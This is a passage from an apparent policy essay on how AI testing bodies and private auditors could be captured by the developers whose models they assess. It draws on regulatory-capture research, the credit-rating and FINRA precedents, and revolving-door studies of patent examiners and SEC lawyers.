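The main reply to these arguments is that an advisory body offers an industry little to capture. Stigler thought industries wanted the state's power to compel, which the British institute and CAISI lack. Araujo and colleagues suggest that a testing body can collaborate better with companies if it leaves regulation to other agencies, and can then advise those agencies on what it learns. A developer has less reason to hide a problem from scientists who cannot stop a launch. Staying out of regulation has also helped the first institutes remain small and expert, and has kept them out of some political fights.

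Supporters of a mandate can answer that a tester without powers is still valuable to a developer because its involvement reassures customers and legislators. The developer can tell them that government scientists have examined its model, and few will ask how much the scientists were allowed to see. Olney valued the railway commission for much the same reason.

They can also cite Araujo and colleagues' own explanation of why companies cooperate. Being part of government has probably helped the institutes negotiate access, because companies that refuse risk stronger enforcement later. If so, a voluntary tester's bargaining power depends on the possibility of regulation. Developers who lobby successfully against binding rules make regulation less likely, so the tester has to ask for less to keep its access. This is probably the best argument for the view, because it explains how lobbying Congress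 or the White House could weaken a testing body that no lobbyist had approached.

Araujo and colleagues acknowledge the concern that voluntary cooperation may reduce the appetite for effective regulation, and they see some advantages in a single agency that combines technical expertise with regulatory power. They prefer to keep testing and regulation separate, but this requires a regulator able to act on the tester's advice, which Britain does not yet have for frontier models. If Parliament created one and kept it separate from the institute, the regulator could compel access and the institute could run its tests without developers' permission. Developers would still want to influence the institute, because the regulator would rely on its reports.

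## The view that testers should be independent of both government and developers

Some writers fear that a public testing body would grow too close to developers, and that a voluntary one depends too much on developers' consent. They would have private organisations do the testing, licensed or supervised by the government. Their proposals differ on who pays the testers, who chooses the tester for a given model and who can dismiss that tester. A developer's influence over the results would depend largely on those details.

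### Testers that developers hire

Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, argue that officials lack the technical skill to write detailed rules for AI, while leaving the rules to industry takes value judgements away from elected governments. They propose that the government set the outcome it wants and license several private regulators that can show they achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, but could choose between them on cost and efficiency and switch later. In theory the regulators would not compete on leniency, because each would have to meet the government's standard to keep its licence. Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be a customer in such a market.

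In their worked example, on biological weapons, a government would set a date by which every frontier developer needed a paid contract with a licensed red-teaming company. A panel of experts would license companies whose testing justified high confidence that a model would not help terrorists produce dangerous toxins. The panel would keep reviewing the companies' methods, and the government could suspend or revoke a licence.

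Ball, who took much of his inspiration from an earlier version of that paper, would make participation optional. A commission of agency heads and members appointed by Congress and the president would license private bodies to audit participating developers once a year. In return, certified developers would be immune from claims in tort (the law of civil wrongs) over harm that users cause by misusing their models, unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If the commission found a private body negligent, it could revoke its licence, and every developer that body had certified would lose this immunity. Ball hopes this would prevent a "race to the bottom", because careful developers would avoid a lax certifier whose other clients might cause a disaster.

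The threat of revocation would be less convincing in an industry with about five frontier developers. If three of them used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits, and the commission might hesitate to do it. Ball calls the penalty a blunt instrument and intends it only for serious misconduct, so a somewhat lenient certifier might face little risk of losing its licence.

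### Hassabis's standards body

Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a single testing organisation in July 2026. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. The brokers fund FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it.

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes that developers at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. The new body would decide which models counted as frontier and would work with federal agencies on national security tests. It would consult developers on the first tests and later build its own, which it would keep secret so that nobody could train a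 model to pass them. Industry would probably provide most of the funding. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI, but Hassabis does not say how many seats developers would hold, who would appoint the members or who could dismiss the testers.

The plan quickly won support from technology executives. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella among its backers and reports that the White House was considering a version supervised by the SEC. Even David Sacks, whose phone call reportedly stopped the May signing ceremony, thought it better than direct government regulation. His support might mean that Hassabis had found a workable compromise, or that opponents of regulation expected the body to be lenient. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, preferred a federal agency that could block releases from its first day,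 according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

By mid-September, OpenAI was working with Anthropic and Google on a body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reports that a draft executive order to create a self-regulatory organisation circulated inside the administration but stalled. The White House settled for the voluntary pact of September, which six companies signed. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* notes that the pact includes independent audits.

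### A clearinghouse that assigns the auditors

Hadfield and Clark's scheme and Ball's both let a developer pick its own tester. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) instead proposes a new federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each audit. Developers would still pay, but they could not reward a lenient auditor with more work. Because participation would be voluntary, though, a developer that disliked its auditors could presumably leave, as it can leave a voluntary access agreement today.

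| Proposal | Who licenses the tester | Who pays | Who chooses the tester | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadfield and Clark | Government | The developer | The developer | The developer, by switching; government, by revoking the licence |
| Ball | A government commission | The developer, if it opts in | The developer | The developer, by leaving; the commission, by revoking the licence |
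| Hassabis | A single body under federal oversight | Mostly industry | Nobody, since there is only one | Not stated |
| Federation of American Scientists | A federal clearinghouse | Developers that opt in | The clearinghouse | Presumably the clearinghouse |

### Why supporters expect less capture

If there were several licensed testers, a developer that captured one would not control all the testing. Hadfield and Clark add that rival testers would have a reason to expose one that cheated, and that officials could compare results from several sources. They also expect oversight to become easier, because a government might supervise five or ten private regulators instead of 1,000 AI companies.

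That last advantage disappears for frontier models, since there are already only about five developers to supervise. The small number also weakens the case for competition. Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three companies could hardly sustain a competitive market of regulators. Even with five, a specialised tester might have only one or two clients, and losing one could put it out of business. The tester would then depend on a developer's goodwill at least as much as the British institute does, for income as well as access.

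Supporters also want to keep politicians from influencing test results. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standard-setting and auditing to a regulator that the White House controls. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have left federal agencies less independent and more open to partisan influence. CAISI's recent history partly supports this concern. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after about three months, and Kahn reports that the centre was believed to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

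But the private testers would still need a licence. A president able to pressure the licensing agency could have it threaten the licence of a tester that reached an unwelcome result, and the federation's clearinghouse would be just as vulnerable to political pressure. Ball tries to limit the danger by giving his commission power to license and investigate private bodies but no broad power to make rules. That limit would probably protect routine decisions better than controversial ones. Hadfield and Clark themselves think legislators might face pressure to take over from the private regulators after a serious accident.

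### The credit rating agencies

Banks have already paid private organisations to judge their products. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they bundled mortgages and other debts into securities and paid a credit rating agency to rate how safe each one was. If one agency refused the top rating, AAA, the bank could try another. Many investors relied on the ratings, and the securities lost much of their value when the housing market collapsed.

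In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from pools of debt. They found that a leading rating agency had often rated a larger share of a security AAA than its own model supported. Securities with larger adjustments later suffered more severe downgrades. Before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated securities met only the agency's standard for AA, the next category down. After accounting for both the enlarged AAA shares and the failure to meet the AAA standard, Griffin and Tang found that the average AAA portion had only enough protection against losses for a BBB rating, which is close to the lowest investment grade.

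These figures show leniency but don't prove its cause, since the analysts might sincerely have been too optimistic. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, come closer to testing the effect of competition. They found that as a third agency, Fitch, took business from Moody's and Standard & Poor's, the two older agencies gave higher corporate ratings, and those ratings became worse at predicting default. This gives reason to doubt that competition alone would keep AI testers honest.

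Hadfield and Clark treat the rating agencies as a warning about lack of oversight, since the agencies were protected from liability for their errors and no government body formally supervised them. In a regulatory market, officials would check the testers' results and could take away their licences. This reply is reasonable, but it requires officials who can recognise a lenient test. Bond defaults eventually show which ratings were wrong, whereas a lax test for biological weapons skills might cause no visible harm for years and then lead to a catastrophe. Hadfield and Clark concede that governments would still need more technical experts of their own, so private testing would not remove the shortage of expertise that makes public testers easy to influence.

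### How an industry-funded body could repeat the problem

Hassabis's plan would stop developers from shopping around, because there would be only one tester. But the tester would depend on the developers as a group for most of its money, and they would help to design its first tests. If the government later made those tests compulsory, it would be enforcing a standard that the industry had paid for and helped to write, which resembles the regulatory capture that Stigler described.

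FINRA's own record is not reassuring. It has the power to label high-risk brokerages as "restricted". Kahn describes an analysis by SLCG Economic Consulting, which found that FINRA applied the label to no firm in the first year, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved it. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, and its clients may profit from a harsh view of brokers, so its count is not neutral. But a former head of enforcement at FINRA has also said that FINRA's fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay them occasionally than to comply.

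FINRA tries to protect itself by giving public representatives more seats on its board than industry representatives. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy warn that this may not be enough, since the public members can develop conflicts of interest over time. They compare industry funding of AI evaluation to the way banks paid for ratings. They propose dividing the work so that AI companies would pay for shared testing equipment, while institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. No money from the companies would go towards defining what "safe" means. Any agreement would also tie several years of funding to model access, including access to unreleased models, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either.

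Besides being too lenient, such a body could adopt rules that serve the companies writing them. The chief executive of the Canadian AI company Cohere fears this and has accused the leading American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which should protect most small firms, but the body would decide where the frontier begins.

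### A compulsory fund for independent verification

Independent verification organisations, the licensed private auditors in two of the bills before Congress, face the same difficulty if developers hire them. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends that the law require AI companies to pay into a common fund. An administrator independent of both companies and auditors would choose an auditor for each job and pay it for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it found. A company could object if the auditor had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right qualifications, but could not pick a replacement.

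A separate oversight body would license the auditors, inspect samples of their work and revoke the licences of any whose work was inadequate. It would conduct no evaluations itself. Auditors could not sell the companies they evaluated advice on fixing problems, because auditors hoping for such work might soften their findings. They could also report that a company had supplied too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information.

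The compulsory fees are modelled partly on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American public companies. Those companies must pay for it by law. Kalkar and colleagues contrast this with Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about online content. Meta put an initial $130 million into an irrevocable trust, but the board still relies on Meta to top it up, and the trust does little for the board's independence if Meta can decide not to.

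Recent state laws adopt only parts of this design. A California law passed in September 2026 lets organisations obtain official designation as verifiers but does not require developers to use them. From 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual audits by auditors who are financially independent of them, but its law names no authority to license those auditors.

A common fund would remove the most obvious reason for an auditor to please a developer, and it addresses the problem seen with the rating agencies better than competition does. It would do less to prevent cultural capture. Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge that there are few qualified evaluators and that many share professional and social circles with developers' staff. Many of the institutions they describe do not exist yet. The authors work for organisations in the evaluation field, which could gain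 from a legal requirement to buy evaluations.

Their plan would also give the fund's administrator considerable power. Developers could no longer choose a friendly auditor, but they would have a strong reason to influence the administrator who made the choice. Auditors would too, since the administrator would control most of their income. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose that a publicly accountable body approve the fund's budget and fees, which would give the government a role in an arrangement meant to keep it at a distance.

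## What counts as evidence that a testing body has been captured

Critics have predicted that compulsory public testers, voluntary ones and private auditors will be captured. Checking these predictions requires a way to recognise capture, and the signs people usually cite are unreliable.

A lenient finding can be evidence of capture. A testing body might clear a model because the developer pressured it, but also because the model is safe, the tests missed something, or the developer pointed out a real mistake in the first draft of the report. The published report could look the same in all four cases.

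A director who used to work for a developer is similarly weak evidence of capture. Few people know how to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and many of them learned at the companies, so an independent body would probably hire some former employees too. Carpenter and Moss describe a telecommunications commissioner who cast a pivotal vote in several decisions that pleased the industry and, just over a year later, took a senior job at a company the agency regulated. They argue that it is reasonable to suspect capture in this case, but that these facts alone don't prove it.

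### Carpenter and Moss's three requirements

Carpenter and Moss define capture as a repeated diversion of regulation from the public interest to the industry's interest, "by the intent and action of the industry itself". Anyone alleging it should therefore do three things:

1. Give an account of the public interest that others could dispute and show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from that interest and towards the industry's.
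3. Show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, and pushed hard enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

To meet the first requirement, Carpenter suggests in ProMarket that critics could measure an agency against the laws Congress has passed. No statute authorised CAISI, so its critics had no such law to measure it against. A testing mandate would supply one, although some mandates would be more useful than others. The SAFE AI Act would have the government set safety standards, while the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding ones. Critics could also choose a narrow principle that nearly everyone would accept, such as that a tester should accurately report every dangerous ability it finds.

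The second requirement needs a baseline. If a body has been lenient since it opened, there will be no shift in its own practice, so a critic would have to compare that practice with its statute or with another country's tester. A single softened report would not be enough, because the definition requires repetition.

Most allegations fail on the third requirement, because critics tend to show that an industry had a motive without showing that it acted on it. Carpenter and Moss criticise a 1992 argument by the economist Kip Viscusi about limits on cotton dust in factories. Large firms had stopped asking for changes to the limits once they complied with them, and Viscusi presumed that they now valued the rules as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rules might have survived because of inertia, the difficulty of changing any American law, or public support. If developers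 one day stop complaining about compulsory testing, that will not by itself show that they have captured the testing body.

Stigler told researchers to deduce a law's purpose from who gained by it. The economist Roger Noll objected that almost any regulation moves money around, so a search for winners is practically certain to find some. Carpenter points out in *Detecting and Measuring Capture* (2013) that an agency's decisions may also match an industry's wishes because the public wants the same thing.

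The standard is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, the former airline regulator, probably comes closest to meeting it, but even there they find the proof of the industry's role incomplete. They admit that they may miss real cases of capture, but consider false alarms far more common at present. Such strictness is sensible for scholars, but legislators cannot always wait for this level of proof, and they do not need it to adopt an inexpensive precaution such as a conflict-of-interest rule.

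The executive order of June 2026 is unusual because the industry's action is the best documented part of the case, while there is no account of the public interest that explains why a 30-day review was too short.

Requiring intent also excludes some of what people fear from information capture. If a testing body borrows a developer's biology test and the test happens to miss a danger, that is not capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition, because nobody planned it. They also count a change in officials' outlook as cultural capture only if firms deliberately set out to produce it. A broader definition, which requires only that the industry's influence steered the tester, could include both the borrowed test and an unplanned change in outlook. Intent matters most to someone accusing a company of wrongdoing. It matters much less to an official deciding whether to pay for an independent test,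 because the public is equally exposed whatever the developer intended.

### Strong and weak capture

Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still gains something from the regulation compared with having none, and strong if the public would do better to abolish the regulation or replace it completely.

A tester that tones down its public reports but still finds flaws that developers then fix would be weakly captured. A tester would be strongly captured only if its approval did more harm than good. This could happen if hospitals and banks relied on a worthless government test and dropped precautions they would otherwise have taken.

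The regulator's motives do not affect this comparison, so an agency could act wholly in the industry's interest and still be only weakly captured, provided the public benefited overall. Carpenter's essay in ProMarket defines strong capture somewhat differently, as the industry in effect writing and carrying out the policy. If developers wrote every test a government used, and the tests caught serious dangers, that would suggest strong capture by the essay's definition but weak capture by the book's. The book's definition is more useful for deciding whether to keep a testing body, and the essay's for deciding how urgently to reform it.

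If most capture is weak, as Carpenter and Moss suspect, there will often be evidence that developers have some influence over a testing body, but that evidence will rarely justify closing it. Even strong capture need not lead to deregulation, because where companies have weakened the rules, the remedy may be a new agency with stricter ones.

### What expert interviews can establish

Much influence leaves no public record, so researchers ask people who have seen it. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews in January and February 2024. One was with a current congressional staffer, one with a former staffer, and the rest with academics, researchers, and members of think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of them in Europe. Wei and colleagues did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI. They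 showed each interviewee a list of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

| Channel of influence | What it involves | Interviews naming it, out of 17 |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and remedies officials discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings and events | 13 |
| Academic capture | Shaping research through funding and computing power | 10 |
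| Information management | Withholding facts or selecting favourable ones | 9 |
| Status | Benefiting from officials' deference to technical or social standing | 7 |
| Media capture | Influencing news coverage | 7 |
| Donations and gifts | Offering money, hospitality or prestige | 4 |
| Procedural obstruction | Delaying the work of standards bodies | 1 |
| Information overload | Giving officials more material than they can assess | 1 |

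Interviewees also discussed the revolving door, personal networks and the capture of private auditors. Most of those who discussed the content of policy feared that capture would produce weak rules or none, and only three said companies might use AI policy against competitors. Nobody suggested that regulators had come to identify with the AI industry, as Kwak thought had happened in finance.

The interviews are most useful for showing how influence works in practice. One former congressional staffer said that companies like to argue over technical details, where officials are at a disadvantage. The staffer compared this to disputing the military's statistics when only the military can produce them. A testing body could easily be in the same position with a developer. Another interviewee described dinners that pushed gift limits as far as their wording allowed, which no lobbying register would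 reveal.

The number of interviewees who named a channel of influence does not measure how well that channel works. Fifteen named agenda-setting and one named procedural obstruction, yet a single well-timed delay could matter more than many workshops. The list that Wei and colleagues showed interviewees may also have prompted some answers. They chose interviewees for their expertise and availability, not at random, and asked only about harmful influence. The interviews took place before the US AI Safety Institute signed its first access agreements, so interviewees could not say how an American tester behaved when a developer disliked its results.

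Most of the interviewees did not think that companies had captured American AI policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers against concluding that capture had occurred. The interviewees also disagreed about what the public interest is. They named 14 goals for AI regulation, though preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. The study therefore shows that companies act to influence policy, which helps with Carpenter and Moss's third requirement, but it helps much less with the other two. The AI Accountability Lab's count of 249 instances in news articles has a similar limit, since its researchers state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs.

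### What public comments reveal

Documents let researchers check for influence without relying on anyone's memory. When a US agency considers a rule or asks for information, anyone can usually send written comments, and most agencies publish them. For *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (November 2026), Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. They used a language model to extract the sources each comment cited, then compared businesses with other commenters.

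In one kind of information capture, companies overwhelm officials with technical material. If companies were doing this, their comments should contain unusually large amounts of evidence, but they contained less than those of most other organisations. In comments of equal length, universities, governments, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did, and universities cited research papers about eight times as often. Businesses were also no more likely than other organisations to cite their own work. Of the 779 commenters, 38 accounted for 55% of self-citations, and 13 of those 38 were civil society groups.

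Tran and colleagues conclude that the data give little support to the idea that public comments alone are a means of information capture. The study measured what evidence officials received but not how they used it, and many of the proposals have not led to any rule. The conclusion also covers only public comments, and companies can influence officials in private meetings. A developer's main advantage over a tester is knowledge that nobody else has, such as how it trained its model, and it can use that knowledge without citing anything.

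The method could still work well for a testing body that kept and published its correspondence with developers. Researchers could then compare what each developer asked for with what the testers changed.

### A softened report

Suppose a testing body drafts a report saying that a model gives "substantial" help with cyberattacks. The developer sends comments, and the final version says "some" help. To judge how far this should raise suspicion of capture, an observer needs to estimate how likely the softening would be if the developer had captured the tester, and how likely it would be otherwise. Bayes' rule combines the two estimates:

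odds after = odds before × *P*(softening | capture) / *P*(softening | no capture)

Suppose a captured testing body would soften a report with probability 0.6, and an independent one with probability 0.4, since honest testers also correct overstatements. Seeing a report softened then multiplies the odds of capture by 1.5. An observer who started with a 20% suspicion of capture would raise it to about 27%, or lower it to about 14% if the testers refused to soften the report. With these numbers, either result is only weak evidence.

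If five softened reports were independent, they would multiply the odds of capture by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6, and raise its probability to roughly 65%. But if one cautious editor toned down all five, the last four add very little evidence.

The figures of 0.6 and 0.4 are invented, but research on environmental rules suggests that honest revision is common. *Who Gets Heeded* (Fan and Yao, 2026) compares proposed and final rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency. The agency revised 69.0% of the requirements that at least five commenters had addressed, and 51.5% of the others. Among requirements within the same rule, the difference was too uncertain to establish any link between comments and revision. Most revisions affected requirements that no commenter in the sample had mentioned. These numbers show how often a text changes for reasons unrelated to outside comments, but they do not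 measure capture.

Better evidence would be something that rarely happens without capture, even if it is not very common with capture. For example, a developer might ask the testers to delete a finding without giving a reason, and the testers might delete it although their own staff still believed it. If this had a probability of 0.3 under capture and 0.03 otherwise, seeing it would multiply the odds of capture by ten, raising a 20% probability of capture to 71%.

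### Records that would tell the difference

Successive drafts would show what changed, but someone would have to read them closely. Fan and Yao first used software to compare the wording of 116 heavily discussed requirements, and it classed 58 as merely edited. When they read the texts themselves, asking whether a company would need to behave differently under the new version, they classed 15 that way. For a test report, the equivalent question is whether the new wording would lead a developer or an official to act differently.

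A comment log would record what the developer requested, what evidence it supplied and which requests the testers refused. A body that accepted all 40 of a developer's requests looks much more captured than one that accepted three. Testers can also acknowledge a comment without giving way to it. Fan and Yao cite a study of 854 federal rules in which about two thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no corresponding change.

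Comparing developers would help to rule out technical explanations. If two models performed equally well on the same test and only one developer's report became milder, a general policy of cautious wording could not explain the difference. Such a comparison would not reveal capture by the whole industry, because every developer would get the same leniency. Detecting that would require a second assessment of the same model, perhaps by another country's testers.

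Later incidents can show that a finding was right before testers softened it. One incident proves little, because honest testers also make mistakes. A pattern would be more informative, especially if harm followed more often from dangers that testers played down at a developer's request than from dangers they played down on their own initiative. Griffin and Tang used similar reasoning when they compared adjusted credit ratings with later downgrades. Serious AI incidents may remain too rare for such a comparison for many years.

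Outsiders can see few of these records because the British and American testers disclose little. It is also unclear who should examine them. Carpenter writes in ProMarket that courts are poorly suited to judging capture. Government inspectors general have the necessary investigative powers, but he worries that they are too busy. Universities could examine the records, but many depend on corporate and government money. Ten of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed named academic capture as a channel of influence in AI.

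The grades below apply Carpenter and Moss's requirements to the kinds of evidence a reader is likely to meet.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Reasonable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | A lenient finding, a director from industry, or a rule that benefits developers | Capture is possible |
| Weak | One report softened after a developer's comments | Slightly more suspicion; ask for the drafts |
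| Moderate | Repeated softening with no stated technical reason, or milder treatment of one developer for the same result | Capture is a serious possibility; an outside review is justified |
| Strong | Drafts and comment logs showing that testers dropped findings they still believed, at a developer's request and without new evidence | Capture is likely |
| Very strong | The same records for several reports, with proof of the developer's intent and independent tests or incidents confirming the dropped findings | All three requirements are met |

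## Staff movement between AI developers and government testers

The revolving door is the movement of staff, in either direction, between a public body and the companies it oversees. A move by itself is weak evidence of capture, but researchers in other fields have compared officials' decisions with the jobs they took afterwards. The results vary by agency. Patent examiners were more lenient with the firms that later hired them, while some government lawyers who left for private practice had been tougher than their colleagues.

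### How a job move could affect a test

A tester who used to work for a developer may judge its models leniently out of loyalty to former colleagues or because they still own shares in the company. This would help that company but not its rivals.

Economists use the term rent seeking for leniency meant to win a future job. Such leniency would favour every company a tester might want to work for, and it should increase when those companies are recruiting.

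The hope of a better job can also make a tester stricter. A developer that wants people who can find flaws in its models will be impressed by someone who has already found several. Economists call this the human capital hypothesis, because the tester is building skills to sell later.

Testers can come to share developers' outlook without changing jobs, so those who stay in government may be as lenient as those who leave. This form of influence, called cultural capture, is hard to detect because studies of the revolving door usually compare these two groups.

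### Patent examiners who favoured future employers

The best evidence of leniency comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office. Its examiners decide whether to grant patents, and many later join the law firms that file the applications. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) linked just over one million decisions to the examiners who made them and to the firms that later hired some of those examiners. The office assigns applications roughly at random within each technical speciality, so examiners could not simply choose easy applications from firms they favoured.

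Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. The lower estimate adjusts for how lenient each examiner is in general and how strong each firm's applications are.

An examiner might still have approved a firm's patents, and later applied for a job there, because they admired its work. Tabakovic and Wollmann therefore looked at firms that had never hired the examiner but had offices in the same postal district as the one that did. People often choose jobs by location, so the examiner might have hoped to work at these firms too. Grant rates for them were 6.2% to 11% higher. The favouritism was also strongest in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Patents that examiners granted to their future employers later received 21% to 27% fewer citations, a sign of lower quality.

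This is good evidence that officials treat companies leniently to get a job. It does not show that anyone made an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding would produce the same pattern.

### Lawyers and bank regulators who left after tough enforcement

Lawyers at the SEC, the American financial markets regulator, behaved differently. *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014) traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who worked on 284 civil cases about false accounting between 1990 and 2007. About 31% of them left for private law firms. It measured toughness by the damages the SEC collected, whether the lawyer referred the case for criminal prosecution, and whether the lawyer charged the company's chief executive personally.

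Lawyers who left for firms that specialised in defending clients against the SEC had been tougher on all three measures. When the future employer was at the 75th percentile for this kind of work instead of the median, damages were 28% higher, criminal proceedings 6.8% more likely, and charges against the chief executive 7.4% more likely. These results support the human capital hypothesis, but there were also signs of rent seeking. On some measures, enforcement was weaker when the departing lawyers worked in Washington, near the SEC's senior officials, or joined firms that already employed many former SEC staff.

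The study also found no systematic difference in results for lawyers who had come to the SEC from private firms. This is slight evidence against the idea that officials stay loyal to the industry they came from, but it is a weak test of loyalty to one company because the study did not examine whether lawyers were more lenient toward their own former employer or its clients.

deHaan and colleagues could not see the cases that the SEC investigated and then dropped. A lawyer who wanted to please a future employer might have made sure that no charges were ever filed, and that favour would not appear in the data. A lenient AI tester could similarly leave out an awkward test, and the final report would contain nothing that anyone had softened.

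Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, collected the online CVs of about 34,000 people who had worked for American bank regulators and compared their job moves with the number of severe penalties the regulators imposed in each state and year. More staff moved to the private sector when enforcement was intense, the opposite of what would be expected if they were trading leniency for jobs.

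Lucca and colleagues think this fits "regulatory schooling," their term for officials learning complicated rules and then using that knowledge to get jobs at banks. If so, the danger is that officials who plan to leave may make rules needlessly complex, because they gain from rules that only they understand. But the data cover whole agencies, so they cannot show whether a particular examiner was lenient with a particular bank. Lucca and colleagues call their own test somewhat naive. Cox and Thomas (2019), in *Revolving Elites*, likewise considered the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive about whether such moves had weakened the agency.

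### What the studies imply for AI testers

The patent and SEC findings are compatible because people in the two jobs can impress future employers in different ways. A patent examiner can do it by approving an application the employer has filed. An SEC lawyer's next employer usually wants someone who is good at SEC cases in general, and a record of winning large damages helps show that skill.

AI testers' most likely future employers are the companies whose work they assess, as is true of patent examiners. But those companies also run their own red teams, and a tester who breaks a model's safeguards in six hours has shown the skill they hire for. The company also benefits from the finding if it can fix the flaw. Advice to delay a launch by three months is much less welcome. The prospect of a job at a developer would therefore probably make testers keener to find flaws but more reluctant to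 say that a flaw should stop a release.

Patent examiners also have more freedom to do favours than most AI testers, because the examiners' supervisors approve most decisions with little scrutiny. Every letter to a law firm carries the examiner's name. British testers work in teams and need not identify themselves to the companies, so a junior tester would have trouble getting credit for leniency.

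Unlike its engineers, the institute's leaders are publicly known, and they have more say over what a report concludes. Lucca and colleagues cite a 1986 study which found that commissioners of the US telecommunications regulator who later worked in the industry had voted for its interests more often in their final year of service. An AI testing body might therefore need to worry more about its leaders' next jobs than about its engineers'.

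Private auditors would also be tempted to favour potential employers. Tabakovic and Wollmann cite research that found credit rating analysts gave modestly higher ratings to companies they later joined. Another study they cite found about the same favouritism among a different group of analysts, but these analysts were more accurate than their colleagues overall.

### Former developer staff at the British institute

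Several of the UK AI Security Institute's senior technical staff came from companies whose models it tests. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, led teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, previously led OpenAI's governance team. Others came from elsewhere. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, according to the institute.

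In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving writes that he left industry because he thought safety research was progressing too slowly and because market forces constantly pressed AI companies to put speed before caution. He had also grown uneasy that safety work inside the companies speeds up AI progress. These criticisms do not suggest a wish to protect a former employer. He writes that most people at the companies "mean well", which a critic could take as a sign that he shares their outlook, though it might simply be true. Because the essay is also a recruitment notice, Irving would be unlikely to dwell on conflicts of interest in it.

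Below senior level, the institute's staff can earn up to £145,000 (about $195,000) a year. The Star reports that many of them turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, and that some call their time in government a "tour of duty". People who gave up that much money probably care about the work, but a tour of duty is temporary, and a tester who then joined a developer could earn ten times as much or more. At the patent office, examiners with two years' experience earn roughly $75,000 to $104,000, and starting salaries for patent attorneys reach about $160,000. There was measurable favouritism there despite the much smaller pay gap.

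Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, had a more direct conflict of interest. He was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was expected to reach $900 billion, so he gave up a large gain by selling.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests* (2025) lists four investments that fell directly within the institute's work: Anthropic, Conjecture, Lakera and Stability AI. Hogarth sold the first three at their value on the date he became chair in June 2023, so he could not profit from any later rise in their value, even if the sale took months. He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI. He also agreed to stay out of procurement decisions involving companies in which he had a financial interest, and not to share confidential information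 with his outside interests.

Hogarth remained a partner in the investment firm Plural but agreed to take no part in its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. Selling shares removes a financial motive in a way outsiders can confirm, but it leaves friendships and opinions in place, and an investor in technology start-ups will still know many people in the industry.

### People who leave government for developers

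Officials who negotiate testing agreements with developers learn which demands the government cares about and which it would drop, and they keep that knowledge when they leave. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US AI Safety Institute, reached its testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic and left in February 2025 after about a year, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Such knowledge could help a developer in its next negotiation, even if the official had been fair in office.

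Rishi Sunak, who created the British institute as prime minister, later became a senior adviser to Anthropic. The reviewers who vetted the appointment wrote in *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC* that his last access to government information was 14 months earlier. The Cabinet Office knew of nothing specific that would now give Anthropic an unfair advantage, but the reviewers thought it hard to show that everything he knew was out of date. They also thought it reasonable to be concerned that the company could appear to gain unfair access and influence. Sunak confirmed that he would not advise the company on specific UK policy matters.

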